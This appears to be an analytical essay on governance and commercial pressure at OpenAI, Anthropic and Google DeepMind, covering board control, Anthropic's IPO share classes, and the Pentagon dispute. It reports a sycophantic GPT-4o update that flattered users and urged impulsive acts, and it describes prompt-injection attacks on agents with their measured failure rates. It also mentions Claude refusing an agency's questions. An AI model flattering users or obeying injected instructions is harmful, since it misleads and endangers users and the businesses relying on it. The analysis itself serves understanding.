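On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The board did not need any investor's approval, and Microsoft learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

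Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had changed his mind, also signed. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Altman had his job back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

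The directors could legally dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no employees.

The crisis is better evidence about control than about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated it for OpenAI, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its authority. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. But at the time, the board explained very little to the staff and had no permanent successor ready. More of the staff might have been willing to stay if the board had shown them evidence of a danger. Loyalty to Altman, pressure from colleagues and fear for the company's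 survival may have mattered as much to the signatories as their shares did.

### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would own shares in the business but no longer control it. Former employees and charities objected. OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charitable assets in their states. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and no longer had a cap on profits.

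The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth around $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation can get more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It appoints all the company's directors and can remove them, so it doesn't need a majority stake to keep control.

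The attorneys general attached several conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on its board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

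On paper, the new structure is stronger than the 2023 arrangement, which had no committee with a specific power to stop a release and no comparable agreement with the states. However, when it took effect, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the company neglected its mission, the foundation's directors would mostly have to remove themselves from that board. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two foundation directors would not sit on the company's board, but Kolter counts as one of them.

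The foundation's wealth creates a second difficulty, because it gives even directors with no interest in getting rich a reason to hesitate before halting a release. If a halt lowered the company's value by 10%, a $130 billion stake would lose $13 billion that could otherwise go to charity.

### The foundation's money

When OpenAI completed its restructuring, it said the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health, including research into curing diseases, and to "AI resilience", which means technical work to help society withstand the risks of AI. The commitment equaled about 19% of the value of the foundation's stake at the time, but OpenAI set no date for spending the money and did not say how much would go to each area.

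In March 2026 the foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion within twelve months on medical research, AI resilience, programmes on jobs and community groups. One billion dollars is under 1% of its $130 billion stake. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year, which here would be $6.5 billion. That is a demanding standard for a young organisation whose wealth is almost entirely in one company's shares, but the first year's promise is modest by comparison.

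It is unclear how much had gone to safety by late 2026. Neither promise specified an amount for safety, and the foundation's 2026 tax return, which has to list its grants, is not due until 2027. If a quarter of the first billion went to AI resilience, that would be $250 million, but that category covers biosecurity and other work as well as research on making models safe.

None of this money is part of what OpenAI the company spends on safety. A grant to a university does not give OpenAI's own safety teams more chips or staff. It may do more good than spending inside the company, because outside researchers do not need a product team's permission to publish. But a company that cited its foundation's grants while refusing its own researchers' requests for compute would be taking credit for another organisation's money.

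### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. Its stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a special share that lets them elect directors. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI.

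The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Unlike OpenAI's foundation, the trust has no financial stake, so it loses no money if the share price falls. But *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly and has to act through the directors it elects and can remove. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

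Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and gave its founders a special share. The table lists the five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
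| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

A majority of the seven founders decides how to use the Class F share, so four people can outvote every other shareholder on general matters. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' ordinary holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares. At the sale price of $83, these shares were worth about $141 billion, or roughly an eighth of the company.

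Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) counts four of them as the trust's. The trust's hold on the fourth seems weaker. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust nominates this director, but a board committee must consent to any appointment or removal. The founders are expected to control that committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, will sit on it. Head Topics is an automated rewrite of other outlets' reporting, so its details need caution, but Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing itself, also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier".

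The trust can lose its majority on the board if one seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), describes the board shortly before the share sale. A director chosen by the trust had resigned in May, and five months later the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have broken a tie between the two groups.

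Outsiders had little chance of noticing such details. In late October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Anthropic disclosed some of them days later when it filed its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares.

The most important rule concerns how the trust can be dissolved. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), all seven founders can dissolve it by acting with a majority of the shareholders entitled to vote, so each founder has a veto. This protects the trust from outside investors and from a quarrel with one or two founders, but not from all seven founders acting together with staff support.

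The trust's ability to check Anthropic also depends on who its trustees are. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported another appointment in October. Zvi thinks the trustees look suited to governing a company but not to judging AI safety. They could hire expert advisers but would still depend on Anthropic for much of their information.

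### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that its structure may cost them money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning that decisions may conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests". The company also says its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, it tells investors that the trust's and the founders' interests may differ from theirs, and that the arrangement has no direct precedent among listed companies.

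Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. They still have some practical value, since an investor who loses money because Anthropic held back a model will find it hard to claim there was no warning.

Other parts of the document are more reassuring to investors. Zvi interprets it to mean that Anthropic will not slow development unilaterally and expects to fall behind its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The refusal to slow down unilaterally matches the February safety policy, so investors have little reason to expect a costly pause.

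Anthropic's shares were priced at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and ended their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the company's public purpose might lead some investors to pay less. Perhaps investors accept that safety may sometimes come before profit, but the price would look the same if they believed that it never will, or that a reputation for safety is good for sales, and they may equally believe either.

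Anthropic has also promised a public-benefit fund no less than 5% of its stock, and the founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth. At the sale price, 5% of the company was worth roughly $55 billion. This money, like the OpenAI Foundation's, can pay for many things besides safety. The fund will not have a vote on how the company behaves, as the foundation does at OpenAI.

### DeepMind's attempts at independence

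Google DeepMind shows what can happen when a parent company keeps full control. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders had Google promise an ethics board to oversee the use of the lab's technology. Google never published the board's membership. An independent panel reviewed DeepMind's health care work and published critical reports, but the panel ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the health team.

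DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, so that one company would not have sole control over very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Google DeepMind has internal councils on safety and responsibility, but if Google overrules those councils, outsiders have nothing like a Class T share or an agreement with an attorney general to rely on.

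This does not prove that independence produces safer products, and the Future of Life Institute's identical grades for risk assessment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest no such link. A formal structure does give somebody outside management a legal right to object, and makes it harder for management to remove that right quietly.

### If the trust and the founders disagreed

Suppose Anthropic's trust wanted to hold back a new model for six months and the founders wanted to release it. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three, and could dismiss Dario Amodei if he refused to comply. The founders could then ask shareholders to help them dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warned NPR of this danger, saying that founders and employees could "ally against the trustee". They might not need a shareholder vote, since the staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's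 staff did.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold equity worth a combined $232 billion, according to NPR, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the founders' shares, the average for everyone else is nearer $17 million. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days before selling all their shares, and the founders up to a year, so a delay soon after the listing could cost them a lot. A founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $2 billion if the price fell by 10%, although one who kept the promise to donate 80% would personally lose only $400 million.

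But employees who own shares do not always vote to raise the share price. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they worry about AI, and they might side with the trust if they thought a model was dangerous. Zvi reports that the employees' special votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which gives more say to those with less to gain personally. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had no obvious danger to weigh against their jobs, their shares and a popular chief executive, so their letter doesn't show what they would have done if they had seen one.

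If the founders wanted the delay and Wall Street objected, the structure would be very strong. Public shareholders cannot replace a majority of the board, outvote the Class F share or easily force a sale to a less careful owner. Anthropic's arrangement is therefore much better at protecting its leaders' convictions from investors than at protecting the public from those leaders. The Standard reports that the company has planned for the founders' departure. Their special share will eventually expire, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, and the trust will have more influence.

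OpenAI's foundation has broader powers than Anthropic's trust over the board and over individual releases, and state officials can hold it to its conditions. But it shares most of its directors with the company, and much of its wealth depends on the company's success. Altman's return after his dismissal also gave future boards reason to doubt that they could permanently remove a popular chief executive.

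Neither structure removes the commercial pressure that Hermle thinks will defeat any company that puts less weight on profit than its rivals. Some of that pressure comes from contracts, which no trustee or founder can cancel by a vote. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, or about $190 million a day. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, so it can afford a delay of some months. It can pay the rest only if its revenue keeps growing well beyond the $17 billion it earned from July to September.

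## OpenAI's release of a flattering model in April 2025

A company with bills this large needs customers who like its product and keep coming back, which normally gives it a reason to improve it. But in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had done well in user trials and turned out to flatter people whether or not they were right. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

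The release was an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect users' mental health and make them too dependent on the chatbot.

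That account, dated 2 May, was the second. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on an outage.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains ChatGPT models much as it trained InstructGPT, first on sample answers and then by reinforcement learning. Several "reward signals" score each answer on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users. The weight OpenAI gives each signal strongly affects how the model behaves.

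The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks ChatGPT about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody intended it.

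Users rate an answer moments after reading it, before they can know whether a plan it endorsed will fail, so the rating measures how the answer makes them feel at the time. Continued use is a similarly poor guide to a chatbot's quality, since people may return because it helps them or because it never disagrees. OpenAI could have foreseen the problem from Anthropic's published research on sycophancy.

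However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and later research on other models suggests that ratings may be only part of the cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 versions of models from five families. Even before training as assistants, the models tended to defer to a claim in the user's request. At that stage they rarely abandoned an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did abandon answers for that reason.

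*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that agreement with users' opinions grew during training in every model family it covers, but that training on people's preferences was not the main cause. Excessive validation of the user rose sharply at the earlier stage, when the models learned to imitate sample answers. These papers don't test the April update, and thumbs-up ratings from the public may have stronger effects than the preference data used for open models. Still, they suggest that a company can't eliminate flattery just by ignoring thumbs-up ratings.

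### The tests and the decision to release

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it looked for | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Ability in maths, coding and chat, and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful in use | Some experts said it felt slightly off |
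| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No specific test for flattery |
| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not make a launch depend on meeting that standard. Its research on emotional reliance on chatbots was also not yet part of the release process.

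The user trial was badly suited to catching the flattery because OpenAI used much the same measure to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, even if it has become worse in other ways.

OpenAI released the update despite the experts' misgivings because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". It could have delayed this routine update to investigate the experts' unexplained doubts. However, the experts had not explicitly warned about flattery, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, so OpenAI did not knowingly release a model that its own staff had called dangerous.

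OpenAI began releasing the model on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI gave up little by withdrawing the update, because it had an older version ready and users were complaining about the new one. The quick withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how much the company would sacrifice for safety. OpenAI's second account of the episode is somewhat better evidence, because in it the company volunteered the embarrassing fact that it had released the update despite its testers' doubts.

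### New rules, and a model that users wanted back

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, invented facts and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also said it would let volunteers try some models before release.

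Of OpenAI's promises, only the one to block popular models could drive away customers. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it, because a canceled launch may never become public. OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is a better measure than an instant rating, but someone who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for a long time.

In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With some 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. A user trial could easily miss a group this small, since a trial of 1,000 people would include only one or two of them.

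OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but some users protested, and within days it restored the older model for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. Users liked GPT-4o for many reasons, including its writing style, but its warmth was a large part of its appeal.

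### Whether flattery has declined

*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) finds that models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku agree with users much less than earlier systems did, but more often avoid taking a position. These models date from 2024, so the improvement came before the April 2025 release.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores for three generations of Google's Gemini: 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was small by the usual statistical standard, and the scores for 2.0 and 3.0 did not differ significantly.

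In the broadest comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. Results also depend on the kind of flattery a test looks for, so a company could improve on one test and get worse on another. For example, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one test of how quickly a model gives way under pressure and another of how far it validates the user's self-image.

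Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether flattery distorts decisions and whether people want more of it. They gave 1,500 participants tasks such as dividing money between investments, asked which way they were leaning, and then had some of them talk to a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it moved people away from that leaning on average, apparently because it also told them useful things they had not considered.

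Other participants used a version that the researchers had told to flatter more. They found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. This is good evidence that companies can't always please people by flattering them more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level of flattery users like best. If so, competition would discourage companies from either adding flattery or removing it.

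The participants were making economic choices in an experiment, and few people turn to a chatbot for comfort during an investment task. An average over 1,500 people can also hide serious effects on a few of them.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families and state governments have sued OpenAI over harm to such people, but the allegations are unproven. Most of the cases concern GPT-4o over a longer period than the few days when the April update was in use.

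In a 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI, Matt and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT validated the most self-destructive thoughts of their son Adam, who died by suicide at 16. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied the allegations and said that, to the extent his death had any single cause, it was his misuse of the product. Adam died two weeks before the April update, so the update can't have contributed to his death.

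In June 2026 Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI over the suicide of her daughter Alice. She alleges that ChatGPT acted as a best friend and therapist, discouraged Alice from calling crisis lines and urged her to keep chatting (Hamit, 2026, *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Alice had used an older version that is no longer available. It also said it had continued to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress with advice from mental health experts. Carrier's lawyers said 18 similar cases were in a coordinated proceeding in California.

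In another case, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o encouraged her to stop taking her medication. OpenAI said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. The parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI's Model Spec forbids reproducing copyrighted text even if a user asks for it, but treats its guidance on medical advice as less binding, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If the lawyers describe the rules correctly, one would expect this difference from a company that responds to legal risk, because publishers had already sued OpenAI over copyright.

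In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and eight more followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to make them dependent. In addition, they say OpenAI broke its 2023 promise of computing power for safety research.

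Whether such cases make OpenAI more careful depends on whether it has to pay. In 41 lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada, which do not concern flattery, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product, so the law on defective products does not apply. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the company also invokes the constitutional protection of free speech. If courts accept either argument in the cases over GPT-4o, OpenAI will have less financial reason to prevent such harm.

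### A fault that customers notice

Businesses that buy AI agents, which can read email or change files without supervision, worry about a different fault. An outsider can place instructions in a web page or document to make an agent do something its user never asked for, such as reveal the business's confidential records. This is commonly called prompt injection (OpenAI, *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, 2026).

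OpenAI has put a lot of computing power into this problem. In July 2026 it announced an automated tester that looks for such weaknesses and helps train models to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier on the hardest test of direct attacks, which come through the chat itself. Sol failed on only 0.05% of the tester's direct attacks, with no loss of general ability.

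Training the tester took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest later-stage training runs, an amount the company calls unprecedented for purely safety work. The Superalignment team, by contrast, reportedly had trouble getting chips for research that no customer needed yet. OpenAI presents the tester as safety research and doesn't say how much customer demand influenced the decision to build it, but a company interested only in sales would have had good reason to do so.

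The problem is not solved. In August OpenAI published higher failure rates against attacks that reach an agent through outside material such as web pages and email. Sol's average was 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 1% at the lower rate. The odds of a real breach also depend on what the agent has permission to do. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and TechRepublic notes that independent testing is still needed.

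An agent that leaks a business's records costs OpenAI sales, while a chatbot that flatters its users can look like a success in the company's own figures. The business bears much of the loss from a leak, has staff who can trace the cause, and may switch to a competitor. A user told that a bad plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up, renew the subscription and never connect the plan's failure with the chatbot.

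Some customers object to flattery. A law firm that uses a model to check contracts wants it to find mistakes, and participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more flattering chatbot less useful. The commercial pressure against flattery is strongest where people want a correct answer and can check it, and weakest where they want comfort or approval, as many of the people in the lawsuits allegedly did.

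## Military contracts and the limits companies set

Some customers want AI companies to remove safeguards. In February 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused and lost the business, a rare case in which the financial cost of ethics work was easy to see.

### How four companies relaxed their rules

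At the start of 2024, written rules at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic barred the use of their AI for at least some military work. All four companies loosened those rules within 13 months.

| Company | Earlier rule | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | January 2024: removed the words "military and warfare", but still told users not to "develop or use weapons" |
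| Anthropic | One usage policy for all customers | June 2024: let selected agencies use Claude for "foreign intelligence analysis", but kept its ban on "the design or use of weapons" |
| Meta | No use of its Llama models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" | November 2024: exempted American national security agencies and their contractors |
| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | February 2025: deleted the list of banned uses and promised "appropriate human oversight" |

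Google had adopted its ban in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When it dropped the ban, it cited a global competition for AI leadership, which it said democracies should win. Four companies with different histories moved towards military work in about a year, which suggests a shared cause, such as worry about China or the prospect of government contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

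Anthropic also kept loosening its restrictions on military customers. By February 2026 it supported all lawful uses of AI for national security with two exceptions, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It had therefore given up most of its earlier restrictions before it defied the Pentagon.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Dario Amodei rejected this on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He named two uses that Anthropic would not allow:

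- **Mass domestic surveillance.** American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI can combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up.
- **Fully autonomous weapons**, which choose and attack targets without a human. Amodei wrote that current models are not reliable enough for this. He also wrote that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to make them more reliable.

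The first is a moral objection, while the second is mostly a judgement about safety that a better model could change.

The administration claimed that Anthropic was making military policy in place of the government and the American people, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’* (2026). As an example, a defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon's technology chief had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei had answered that the Pentagon could call the company. Anthropic denied that he had said this and said it had agreed to missile defence.

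Besides threatening to end the contract, the Pentagon said it could declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the first of these threats implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential.

On 27 February President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. CTV News reports that no American company had publicly received such a label before.

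The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said the letter covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. An aircraft maker, for instance, would have to stop using Claude on a fighter jet but could keep using it on an airliner. Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute, and offered the military Anthropic's models at nominal cost until it could switch to another supplier. Anthropic was therefore still willing to work for the military, even in wartime.

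### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that Hegseth had misused it to retaliate against Anthropic for its public statements. She found that the Pentagon had wanted "to make a public example" of the company, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that her ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

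The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's use of it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate in battle and that this could cost lives. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

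The evidence about the operation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's February claim that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. The refusals are weaker evidence because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later fixed those problems. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use, but the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

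The majority found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI safety (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). It also excused the Pentagon for skipping steps that the law requires before an exclusion. If the ruling stands, a supplier that builds firm limits into a model risks exclusion from all Pentagon work, even if nobody thinks the supplier means harm.

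On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed the request, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). The government filed its opposition on 18 November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed decisions of this kind in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

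Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for war activities. He also said Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and managing a battlefield, a much broader set of restrictions than the two exceptions the company describes. He may have meant Anthropic's standard terms, but the drafts that could show whether he did are not public.

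### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $14 billion in February, so a $200 million contract was worth at most 1.4% of a year's sales. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business and damaged its reputation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has assessed that figure, and Anthropic has a reason to estimate its losses generously because it is suing over them.

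But Anthropic could not know in February that the damage would be limited. Amazon and Google supply its computing power, and both work for the Pentagon. If Hegseth's first announcement had taken full effect, Anthropic might have lost the chips it needs to train and run Claude. It refused despite a threat that could have destroyed it, so the decision is better evidence of conviction than the size of the contract suggests.

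The refusal also brought Anthropic some benefits. Within days, Claude had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter backing Anthropic, Townhall reports. There is little evidence of how many of those employees Anthropic later hired, or how many of the new users it kept. By the summer its revenue was running at almost five times the February rate, so the dispute did not cripple the company, but demand for its newer models alone could explain that growth.

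Two days before Amodei's statement, Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge, arguing that careless rivals would not stop. Yet it kept its military limits even though it must have expected a rival to take the contract. Conviction alone cannot explain why it dropped one promise and kept the other. A long pause would have threatened its place among the leading companies, while losing the Pentagon as a customer did not. This fits the prediction that companies keep their commitments unless doing so would harm their business too much, though Hegseth came close to inflicting that much harm over the military limits.

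### Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States began attacking Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that the American command in the region uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google's staff had opposed. Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to suggest points of interest and speed up decisions. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April.

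One of the strikes on the first day hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Officials involved in the inquiry say so, and weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk |
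| The military had outdated intelligence about the site | The same officials say so, and satellite images show the changes |
| Some staff relied too heavily on AI in Maven | The same officials say so |
| Claude played a part in selecting the school | Nobody has publicly established this or ruled it out |
| An AI system decided on the strike by itself | The available reports do not support this |

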